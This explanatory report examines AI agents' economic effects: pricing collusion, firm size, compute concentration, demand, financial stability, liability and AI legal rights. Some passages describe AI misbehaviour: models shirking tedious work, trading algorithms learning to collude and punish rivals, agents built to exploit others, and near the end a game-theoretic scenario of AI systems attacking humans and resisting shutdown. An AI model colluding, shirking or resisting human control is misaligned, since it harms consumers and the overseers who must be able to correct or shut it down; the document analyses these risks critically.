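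Keppo and colleagues argue that their data experiment supports the RealPage settlement. The support is indirect, because they hid past prices from one seller and left the other fully informed, whereas the settlement restricts the data behind every landlord's recommendations. Bichler and colleagues ran tests closer to the settlement, in which they hid rivals' prices from both sellers, and prices also fell. Regulators could not easily hide prices in an ordinary shop or online store, because sellers can read any price that buyers can.

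A regulator could instead penalise high prices directly. Garra subtracted each agent's expected damages for overcharging from its profit, which brought prices under the profitability reminder close to the competitive level. The penalty has to grow with the overcharge, because in the model by Joseph Harrington that Garra adapts, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel settles on. This approach would not require proof of an agreement, but a court would have to estimate the competitive price from disputed evidence about costs and demand, whereas an experimenter can calculate it from the demand formula.

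Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole pricing system, including the information it receives, how often it updates and which rivals it faces. Certifying the model alone would mean little, since consumers' share of the gains from trade ranged from 15% to 95% across similar models. Firms could also change the set-up after passing a test, so Bichler and colleagues want them to log the model version, instructions, input data and any human changes to prices.

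## Firm size and market power when AI makes coordination cheap

The pricing experiments fixed the number of sellers. In a real market, that number depends partly on how large a firm can usefully grow, and AI agents could raise or lower it.

### Why one firm does not do everything

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price, write a contract and check the work. An employer avoids much of this by hiring someone and telling them what to do. In his view, a firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs more than buying it from outside.

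Organising work inside a firm is expensive, partly because managers cannot know everything their employees know, and employees cannot put all of it into words. Employees on a fixed wage also gain little from extra effort, so someone has to monitor them. Hadfield and Koh argue that these obstacles come from human nature and need not apply to AI agents. Copies of an AI system can exchange information almost instantly, and a developer can in principle train them not to shirk.

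The argument that AI lets firms grow larger by making coordination easier is stronger for information than for incentives. Wang and colleagues found that current models avoid tedious work when they can, so a firm that runs on agents still faces a gap between what it asks for and what they do. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a firm that spends less on supervising each worker has more to lose if it doesn't check the model itself.

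### When headquarters knows what the shop knows

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people on the spot, so they should make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens when AI turns that knowledge into data that headquarters can own. In their model, managers who own their shops put more effort into them, because they keep something if they fall out with headquarters. Central ownership lets headquarters coordinate the shops. It is certainly the more efficient arrangement if:

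λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of shops, and K is the number that headquarters can process information from. Coordination multiplies the payoff from a manager's effort by λ. Alone, the manager could earn a fraction α of the payoff before it is multiplied.

With ten cafés whose managers could earn a fifth of the payoff alone, coordination must multiply the payoff by more than 6.2 if headquarters can follow only two cafés, but by just over 1.24 if it can follow all ten. The formula exaggerates this difference because it assumes that a café headquarters cannot follow gains nothing from the partnership. If such cafés kept the ordinary payoff, the threshold would fall from 2.2 to 1.24 as headquarters went from following two cafés to following ten, so more processing capacity would still favour central control, but by less.

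Retailing offers some precedent: in the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the US private sector, the equivalent share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invested heavily in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. These are correlations from an earlier generation of software, and growing firms may simply buy more software.

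Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that much of the hard-to-transfer knowledge is at headquarters. A franchise's headquarters staff know about marketing and supply chains, while its local managers follow a manual. AI could give an independent restaurant the same demand forecasts and stock control, and the owner would no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can have this effect, but expect central control to keep its advantage where local operations depend heavily on one another. That would favour large firms more in parcel delivery, for example, than in graphic design.

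Goldfarb's argument works only if small firms get the technology too. In the Census Bureau survey used in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI around the end of 2025, compared with 18% of all firms. But the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the smallest firms adopt AI more than their size alone would predict.

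### Feedback loops

A large firm may also learn faster. Hadfield and Koh describe a loop in which agents do the work, the firm trains them on the resulting data, and the improved agents do the next job more cheaply. Firms staffed by people also learn from experience, but they have to teach each new employee, while a firm using AI agents can copy an improved model to all of them at once.

Suppose costs fall by 20% each time a firm's accumulated data doubles. A firm with 60% of the market gathers six times as much data as one with 10%, so its costs end up 44% lower. It can then undercut the smaller firm, win its customers and collect their data too. If each doubling cuts costs by only 5%, the gap is 12%, which a small firm with better service might survive.

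*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this loop for tasks across a whole economy. If the outputs of different tasks are close enough substitutes, capital can keep flowing to the tasks with the most data, which then generate even more, while people keep doing the rest. If data from each task helps with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks, this imbalance disappears in the long run and machines eventually take over almost all tasks. Even then, without new capital, each halving of the share of tasks that people do takes longer than the last.

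Farboodi and colleagues do not model competing firms, but their reasoning suggests that the loop should favour the leader if each firm keeps its data to itself, because rivals' products usually substitute closely for one another. If an AI developer trains on all its customers' records and sells the improved agent to everyone, that advantage passes from the leader to the developer.

Hadfield and Koh see two ways for firms to spread into new industries. What agents learn in one field may transfer to another, and cheaper coordination lets a single company maintain a wider range of capabilities. The change could be sudden. Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, model firms that merge to combine capabilities, and find that the limits on the largest firm's size jump as the same capabilities become valuable in more markets. Skilled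 AI agents look like a capability that is valuable in many markets. But the model assumes that capabilities are scarce, and a company that can rent the same agents as everyone else has less reason to merge to get them.

### Make or buy

Shahidi and colleagues stress the other half of Coase's comparison, the cost of using the market. AI agents can find suppliers, negotiate, draft contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Reliable digital identities would also make it safer to deal with strangers, even for small purchases. These changes make it easier for a firm to buy what it used to make, which favours small specialists.

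AI is making coordination cheaper both within firms and between them, so the effect on firm size depends on the gap between the two costs. Suppose a manufacturer needs its accounts done. Its own staff would cost $100, plus $30 to manage. An outside specialist would cost $85, plus $60 to find, contract with and check.

| Situation | Make | Buy | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 + 30 = $130 | 85 + 60 = $145 | Make |
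| Both coordination costs fall by 80% | 100 + 6 = $106 | 85 + 12 = $97 | Buy |
| Internal cost falls by 80%, market cost by 40% | 100 + 6 = $106 | 85 + 36 = $121 | Make |
| Both fall by 80%, and the manufacturer's own data cuts its production cost by 20% | 80 + 6 = $86 | 85 + 12 = $97 | Make |

The specialist can do the work for $15 less than the manufacturer, so the manufacturer buys from it when using the market adds less than $15 to coordination costs. If market and internal coordination costs fall by the same percentage, the manufacturer will buy once the fall exceeds 50%. Big firms gain an advantage if internal coordination costs fall much faster than contracting costs, or if their data makes them better at the work itself.

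Some costs of using markets will be hard to reduce. *The Headless Firm* (2026) points to the cost of switching away from the systems that hold a company's records. If moving its accounts elsewhere would cost the manufacturer $40, the supplier can raise its price by almost $40 at renewal, however well the manufacturer's agent bargains. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds the need for accountability. A hospital that assembles a diagnosis service from five vendors still needs somebody to defend the result, so it may prefer to buy the whole service from a single firm that will.

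Where these costs are low, the change could come quickly. *Going Headless?* (2026) argues that customers in fields such as law and accounting bought complete AI products because connecting separate components was too much trouble. When an agent connects the components, customers have much less reason to pay for the complete product.

Smaller firms do not guarantee competition, however. If a thousand manufacturers close their accounting departments and all hire the same outside firm, each manufacturer gets smaller, but that firm has a monopoly on their accounting.

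### Cheaper search and more thorough search

Shopping agents make searching easier and more thorough, and these two changes affect competition differently. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) analyzes them separately. In the model, customers arrive one at a time, each looking for, say, a caterer. They check a caterer against one requirement after another, and reject it at the first one it fails. Each check takes effort, so later customers use earlier results to decide which caterers to check. A good caterer that fails several customers' checks by chance can look so unpromising that nobody checks it again.

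When checks are cheaper, customers become willing to give doubtful caterers another chance, so fewer good firms disappear and consumers gain in the long run. For markets where firms choose their own prices, Lucier and colleagues prove the gain to consumers only for the case where the surviving firms are all alike.

More thorough search can backfire if the platform records only that a caterer failed, not why. Later customers cannot tell a caterer that was fully booked from one that could not handle an allergy. In simulations with 15 firms, 5,000 customers and the most thorough search, an average of 13.3 firms survived when the platform recorded each check, but 6.7 survived when it recorded only overall results.

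Thorough search can also raise prices, even with complete records. Suppose each of three caterers independently has an 80% chance of passing a basic check but only a 20% chance of passing a full check of whether it meets all of a customer's needs. A caterer that passes the basic check has no rival 4% of the time, compared with 64% for one that passes the full check, which can therefore charge more. Lucier and colleagues prove that consumers can end up worse off, although they make fewer bad purchases.

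Many economists expected easy online search to eliminate price differences between sellers, but the differences largely persisted. Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could even widen them by matching people more closely to particular products.

Whether AI agents open up markets also depends on who runs the agents. A platform's own shopping agent can use private data and may work better there, but it can steer customers towards the options that earn the platform most. The platform can also slow down or block agents that customers bring from elsewhere. Shahidi and colleagues want regulators to require interoperability, so that users can take their agents from one platform to another.

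### The market for AI itself

Firms in every industry may end up buying their agents from the same few suppliers. Training a model is expensive, and the developer with the most customers can spread that cost most widely. Shahidi and colleagues expect the market for agents to become as concentrated as the market for models if agent providers need their own models to compete.

Ownership of compute is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. The leading AI developers do not yet use most of the world's compute,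 so challengers can still rent some, but Epoch AI expects that the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

When compute is scarce, its owners can charge what it is worth to the users who value it most, which may be far above cost. Disputes between agents could add to that income. Shahidi and colleagues note that agents should be cheap because they can be copied, but that prices could rise with the stakes if more compute makes an agent perform better. Suppose two companies are fighting over $1 million, and each company's share of the money equals its share of the total compute they use. Each does best by spending $250,000 when the other does the same. Each still receives $500,000, but together they have paid $500,000 to whoever sells the compute.

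The same developer may supply agents to both sides of such a dispute, or to several rivals in one market. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to one firm depends on which agents other firms have. A developer could therefore charge more for agents that keep their owners' prices high when they deal with one another. This would be a kind of collusion, even if the owners had not arranged it. The developer could also sell one firm an agent that exploits the weaknesses of the agent it sold to a competitor.

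Open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, limit what developers of closed models can charge. Suppose a closed model's work on a task is worth $10, an open model's is worth $7, and either uses $1 of compute. A user gains $6 from the open model, so the closed model's developer can charge at most $4. Without the open model or another competitor, it could charge almost $10. Goldfarb expects competing and open models to restrain developers' prices. The limit set by open models weakens if they fall further behind, and it lasts only while somebody pays to train them.

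Open weights do not lower the price of compute. If the compute for the task rises in price to $3, the open model leaves its user with $4, so the closed model's developer can charge up to $6. The developer's margin is still $3, and the extra $2 the customer pays goes to the owners of the chips.

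## Whether spending, credit and financial markets stay stable

If the owners of machines and compute receive nearly all income, somebody still has to buy what the machines make. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, former US labour secretary Robert Reich (2026) writes that AI enthusiasts around San Francisco have no answer when asked who will.

Every dollar a firm takes in becomes somebody's income, as wages, profit, interest or rent, so selling $200 of output creates $200 of income. That income is enough to buy the output if the people who receive it spend it on consumption or new machines.

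Suppose workers spend everything they earn, while owners consume half their income and save the rest. Workers start with 60% of all income. AI then doubles what the economy can produce and cuts workers' share to 10%.

| | Before AI | After, firms invest 90 | After, firms invest 45 | After, firms invest 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible output | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Workers' income and consumption | 60 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
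| Owners' income | 40 | 180 | 90 | 40 |
| Owners' consumption | 20 | 90 | 45 | 20 |
| Output sold | 100 | 200 | 100 | 44 |

At full output, owners would save 90. If firms want to build 90 worth of new machines, everything sells. If they want only 45, goods pile up, firms cut production and incomes fall until owners save no more than 45. In the last column, owners earn the same as they did before AI, and workers have lost almost all their income.

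Buying existing shares does not add to demand, because the seller then has the money and must choose whether to spend it or hold it. Demand falls short when owners as a group try to save more in money and safe assets than others want to borrow and spend. Normally interest rates would fall, making more projects worth building, or prices would fall, letting the same dollars buy more goods. But interest rates can't go far below zero while savers can hold cash, and many prices and wages adjust slowly.

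Brian Albrecht defends the optimistic view in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a scenario by the research firm Citrini in which AI causes a slump. He argues that owners consume some of their income and that their savings pay for investment. He is right that GDP can't grow while every kind of spending falls. But spending equals income in every column of the table, so we can't use that identity to predict which column the economy will end up in.

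Current evidence supports Albrecht's view. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) suggests that AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates (rates after inflation) around the world, whereas a shortage of spending would push them down. Investment should also stay strong under full automation if machines keep earning high returns. Models in which labour's share of income falls to zero require capital to keep accumulating, which means that owners keep investing. The greater danger is that wages will fall during the transition, before owners have found enough to invest in.

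In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas models how far output could fall if AI shifts income from workers to owners, who spend less of it. In one example, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. With no investment in the model, output falls by 48%. With investment included, output still falls if interest rates can't drop far enough. To prevent this, firms would have to invest more than half of output, up from 15% before AI. Imas considers that unrealistic, and output falls by about 63% instead. But Imas thinks output is unlikely to shrink in practice, because that would take near-total automation, owners who find nothing new to want, and governments that do nothing.

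Strong demand does not make the outcome fair. In the table's second column everything sells, yet workers' income has dropped from 60 to 20.

### What a central bank can do

Fornaro and Wolf (2026) show in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* how much depends on interest rates. In their model, workers spend all their wages, and the richest tenth of households own the capital and like holding wealth for its own sake. AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and, once firms have built enough machines, allows the economy to produce 10% more.

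If the central bank keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises by that 10%, and workers' income rises by about 4.5% despite their smaller share. If it instead holds the real interest rate fixed, the model's formulas imply that output falls by 7% and workers' income by about 12%, while owners' income does not change. In this second case, weak sales fully offset the incentive that automation gives firms to buy machines.

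A larger fall in labour's share of income would reduce output more. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, that share falls by about 15 percentage points by 2030. With a fixed real interest rate, output would then fall by 27% according to Fornaro and Wolf's formula.

Central banks usually cut rates in a slump, so the fixed rate is a pessimistic assumption. But Fornaro and Wolf, though they do not predict a slump, find two obstacles to keeping full employment. At first, real wages have to fall for firms to keep everyone on. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and if the central bank fights this inflation, some people will lose their jobs. Later, consumption may be so weak that full employment requires an interest rate below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidising employment, which lowers firms' costs and supports workers' incomes.

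### Why each firm automates anyway

A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the savings, but other firms bear most of the loss in sales when those workers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this in an industry of identical firms.

If a job costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when an AI system does, a firm saves $70 by automating it. With the paper's illustrative parameters, the laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products. Each layoff therefore costs the industry $35 in sales. If seven firms share that loss equally, the firm that automates loses $5 in sales and its six rivals lose $30 between them.

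Jobs also get harder to automate as a firm automates more of them. Suppose integrating AI into the next job costs a firm $50 once it has automated half its jobs and $60 once it has automated 60%. Each firm then stops at 65%, where the integration cost equals its own net gain of $65. If the firms could act together, they would stop at 35%, and automation would raise profits by about $6.10 per job, averaged over all jobs, compared with $1.60 at 65%. If there were very many firms acting separately, they would automate 70% of jobs and gain nothing.

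Firms that foresee the outcome would still automate 65% of their jobs, because that is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. If AI saved only $20 per job and integration cost nothing, all seven firms would automate every job and lose $15 on each. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on each automated job closes the gap. In the main example, the tax would be $30 per job, which is the loss that a firm imposes on its rivals by automating that job.

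In the model's initial setup, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half, the seven firms would still automate 61% of jobs.

A more serious weakness is that the paper's measure of welfare adds up profits and wages but leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. Firms in the model always sell everything they make, because the price falls until buyers take it all. Customers who still have an income therefore get the same goods for less money. Much of the revenue that firms lose is a gain to these customers, so the model does not show that the economy as a whole wastes anything.

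Resources are wasted if prices are slow to fall and machines and people stand idle. Fornaro and Wolf find a similar externality in that case, and even firms that automate can end up selling less. But the slump disappears in their model if the central bank maintains full employment. The layoff externality is therefore most dangerous when monetary policy can't stimulate demand any further. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs have not yet been large enough for the externality to be visible, and the Stanford institute SIEPR finds little evidence so far that AI is reducing employment.

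### A town of agents that barely spend

If AI agents handled money, their spending habits could affect demand. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, in which 100 language-model agents worked shifts, bought things and ran some of the 762 businesses. In one experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees. After 311 hourly steps, about 13 simulated days, they still held 96.7% of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

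Extra spending by customers also did little to raise wages. Raising the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold increased business revenue 4.6-fold, but wages rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. Owners changed only 0.3% of menu prices.

Regmi and colleagues contrast the agents with human households, which typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall. The agents may be less unusual than this contrast suggests, because the periods differ. One of the two studies they cite for the human range, by Johnson, Parker and Souleles, found that Americans spent 20 to 40% of a tax rebate over three months. Spread evenly, that would be 3 to 6% in 13 days, though people often spend faster at first.

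There are also good reasons not to treat the result as a law of agent economies:

- **One model.** The transfer experiment used only Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. In the ordinary version of the town, replacing it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome measured and lowered median wealth by 23%. Both are small open-weight models.
- **Little to do with money.** The spending actions that the paper names are buying food and paying other agents. An agent with no rent to pay and no children has few reasons to spend more.
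- **Unused options.** Agents set prices about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would change anything.

The agents in this town also took the place of people, whereas a real shopping agent acts for someone who wants things and can take back any money it doesn't spend. Hoarding by agents would threaten demand mainly if people let agents decide how much to save, or if agents owned money themselves.

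### Traders that react alike

Automated trading was destabilising markets well before language models. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast. The official inquiry found that a fund had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of index futures at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. A five-second halt in futures trading stopped the fall. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews research finding that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse.

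Even simple programs could cause this by reacting to one another. Borrowing creates a similar loop. Suppose a fund holds $100 of shares, bought with $20 of its own money and $80 of borrowed money, and its holdings may not exceed five times its own money. If prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth $95 and the fund's own money falls to $15. It can now hold only $75 of shares, so it must sell $20 of them. If many funds hold the same shares, their sales push prices down again and force more sales.

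AI could strengthen this loop by leading more investors to hold the same assets and sell on the same signals. The twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested differed widely in risk tolerance, so investors using a mix of them would not all sell at once. That protection would disappear if most investors relied on one model, or if a developer's update changed how millions of portfolios responded to bad news.

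AI traders may also harm markets by learning to compete less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated informed investors that learned to trade by trial and error. The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would, which protected their joint profits. Sometimes they did this by punishing any trader that traded more aggressively. In other cases, a shared flaw in how they learned led them to abandon aggressive strategies for good after a few unlucky results. Either way, prices reflected less of what the traders knew, and the market became less liquid. The study used simple learning algorithms, so it doesn't show how language models would trade.

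Trading speed is a separate problem, and language models may add little to it. The races between high-frequency traders that Aldridge describes last microseconds, while a language model usually takes seconds to answer. Language models are more likely to be used for choosing investments than for racing to trade first. One remedy for the speed race is to collect orders over a short interval and clear them together at a single price, so that arriving first brings no advantage. But prices then take longer to reflect new information. When Taiwan's stock exchange replaced such auctions with continuous trading in 2020, liquidity improved for small and medium-sized companies. An auction also cannot supply buyers if every agent wants to sell.

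Regulators worry that AI could make financial markets less stable, but they have little direct evidence. In a 2025 report on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England warned that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The same year, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England pointed to recent incidents in which developers struggled to control AI agents, and to financial firms' growing dependence on the same technologies and providers. It also said that selling by hedge funds with large debts and similar strategies had helped push up French government borrowing costs, but it did not attribute that selling to AI.

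### Borrowing to build AI

The Bank of England's warning about AI borrowing concerns a different risk, which would exist even if humans made every trade. The Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with strong credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Dina's *'Not everybody always wins'* (2026) reports an earlier Bank figure of about $450 billion for AI debt issued in 2026, which evidently uses a wider definition.

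Bonds are only part of what the largest cloud companies owe. A cloud company can have a separate company borrow to build a data centre, then lease the building and guarantee some of the payments. The cloud company does not list the loan among its own debts, but it may still have to pay if the project fails. According to Morningstar, the Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies owe more than $4 trillion, including such commitments.

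The Bank of England calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing can make demand look stronger than it is. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

Chips are also poor security for a loan. Suppose a company buys $100 of chips with an $80 loan, and the chips lose 30% of their value in a year. Unless it has repaid at least $10 by then, it owes more than the chips are worth. Lenders therefore depend on AI revenue arriving on time. If that revenue is late, borrowers that need new loans to repay old ones could default even though their data centres work.

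A fall in share prices would also affect households that have never lent to an AI company. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, considers a fall in American share prices from 40 times company earnings to 30, slightly above the long-run average. Households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose around $10 trillion. If they cut their annual spending by one to three cents per dollar lost, total spending would fall by $100 billion to $300 billion a year, or up to about 1% of US output. The lower figure is more plausible because the rich own most of the shares and adjust their spending little when their wealth changes.

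Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November 2026, then recovered part of it, and the effects on other markets were limited, according to Morningstar. The Bank expects that a more severe fall might force investors to sell government bonds and other assets to cover their losses.

The risks from AI trading and AI borrowing could combine. According to Hedgeweek, the Bank warned in July 2026 that disappointment about AI could cause a large fall in share prices, which borrowing and crowded "momentum" trades, which follow recent price movements, could make worse. Trading agents that all followed the same trend would add to the crowding. Using a variety of models would reduce this danger, but would not help a company that had borrowed too much.

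Debt that finances AI goes bad if AI earns less than investors expect. If AI succeeds, the defaults may instead be on mortgages and car loans, which banks make on the assumption that borrowers will keep their wages. Many of the cognitive workers who lose their jobs in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would have had good pay and credit records when they borrowed.

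## Contracts, liability and property for AI agents

When a borrower defaults, the lender can go to court because the borrower is legally identifiable, the promise is enforceable, and the court can seize property. Markets more generally need identifiable parties, enforceable promises, someone who can pay for harm, and reliable records of who owns what.

Hadfield and Koh point out that even identity is partly a legal invention. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects so that it could tax them, and companies today must register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents have no equivalent system, and they strain each of the four requirements:

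- **Identity.** If a marketplace bans an agent for fraud, its operator can start an identical copy under another name. An update can also put a different model behind the same name, so a good record may reveal little about the next deal.
- **Promises.** An agent that agrees to deliver next month may no longer exist by then.
- **Harm.** An agent has no money of its own, and an anonymous operator may be impossible to find.
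- **Ownership.** Whoever has the key to a digital wallet controls the money in it, and any number of copies can have the same key.

Companies are already in dispute over how AI agents identify themselves. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity disguised its shopping agent as a human customer. Perplexity argued that a user's agent has the same permissions as the user.

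### One failed purchase

Suppose the owner of an American café tells an agent to buy an oven for up to $2,000. The agent orders a non-returnable one for $1,900, but the café's wiring cannot power it.

If an AI agent buys something by mistake, its owner almost certainly has to pay. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A court might cancel the sale if the seller knew about the mistake, but that rule is hard to apply when the seller is also using an agent. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew. That test may not work for AI agents, because nobody writes a language model's replies in advance.

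If an AI agent makes a bad purchase, its developer probably owes the owner little. The developer's terms of service usually cap what it must pay, and American product liability mainly covers injury and damage to other property. A new EU directive treats software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026 as a product, but it does not cover bad purchases either. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case.

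| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent chose badly within its instructions | Café owner |
| The agent broke a spending limit that the seller could not have known about | Café owner |
| The seller's agent gave the wrong power requirements | Seller |
| The seller was a fraud run by an anonymous agent | Café owner, unless the card company refunds the payment |

A human buyer who broke the spending limit would owe the café owner compensation, but software has no assets to pay it with. The third row follows *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

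### Who should pay when an agent causes harm

If the principal is fully responsible, sellers know whom to sue. But Hadfield and Koh note that the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and instructions to agents are becoming more general. The café owner cannot inspect the model, but its developer can test it and spread the cost of errors across all customers. Developer liability works less well for open-weight models, because a user may have altered the model before it caused harm.

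Registration would link each agent to a person or company responsible for it. It could also preserve a record of past behaviour, so that agents with a bad record lose business. Hadfield and Koh warn that an agent with a permanent record might be excluded over one accident, and that agents might falsify their records. They also suggest licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance. The café owner could use the register to find out whom to sue, but not whether that person or company has any money.

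Compulsory insurance or a bond would provide the money to compensate people harmed by agents. An insurer that covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing $10,000 of harm, expects to pay $1 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will almost never pay more than $1.3 million. But if all the agents run on one model and fail together, it has a 1% chance each year of owing $100 million. Claudio Zucca argues that such shared defects prevent insurers from pooling risk (summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Zucca adds that the developer's incentive to prevent these defects then matters most, but that the developer currently bears only a small fraction of the harm.

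The remaining proposal is limited legal personality, under which an agent could be sued and would hold assets for a court to seize. Zucca objects that owners could divide a business among many AI entities at almost no cost. Suppose the law requires each entity to hold $10,000. An owner with $1 million could set up 100 of them, and someone who suffers $500,000 of harm from one could recover only $10,000. A single company holding the $1 million could have paid in full. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports a similar warning from two researchers. Lawmakers could tie the required capital to the amount of business each entity does, or let courts hold the owner liable.

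American states are moving in opposite directions on legal personality for AI agents. In July 2026, Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of the company Norm Ai proposed a new kind of company run by an AI agent. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) explains that such a company could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, within a supervised trial scheme. Each would have one human or corporate member. Stan notes a conflict of interest, since the secretary of state would run the scheme and the chief executive founded the firm building it.

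Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, and Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls such laws premature and too categorical. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), Ohio's bill would stop AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. The bill's sponsor told News From The States that courts should blame the human, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

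For ordinary purchases, having a registered principal backed by insurance seems better than giving the AI agent legal personality. Claimants have someone to sue and a source of compensation, and owners don't gain another way to limit their liability. Developers should also pay for harm caused by defects that principals cannot detect.

### The case for contract and property rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to give AI systems rights in order to protect people. They consider systems that plan strategically, have some power and pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Under present law, the owner of such a system can delete it, retrain it or take everything it earns. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the resulting conflict with invented payoffs:

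| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People do not attack** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000. No court could enforce a promise not to attack, because the winner might destroy the court. But a court can enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine formula. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from an attack. The AI system would also need property rights to keep its earnings, and the right to sue people who damage it.

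Once AI systems own something, courts can fine them. Salib and Goldstein would use fines to enforce duties, such as keeping records of how the systems use compute. They would not give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, or a right to comprehensive privacy.

The calculation ignores the fact that future gains may count for less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein are wrong that allowing for this would generally just require more trades. With a discount factor of δ per trade, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Daily trades meet this condition at discount rates up to about 24% a year, but yearly trades only up to 0.06%. Even with no discounting, a 0.1% chance at each trade that the relationship ends would make attacking more attractive than trading. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge,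 because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too.

Trade also has to stay worthwhile for the AI system. A system short of chips may gain by hiring people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, because that frees chips for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy, feeding and heating people uses up the energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in that case.

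The most serious objection to giving AI systems rights is that wealth could help one become powerful enough to win a conflict with humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that, for the systems they have in mind, conflict is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. This reply depends on their assumption that such a system would otherwise attack. If training and monitoring would have kept it under control, giving it money to spend on influence or more compute would add to the danger.

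*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that AI personhood would be unjustified and disastrous, and that natural persons should stay in control. Other critics, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, worry that rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) replies that American law would still allow suspending a system if it is preserved so that it can be restarted, but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

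### When AI systems keep what they earn

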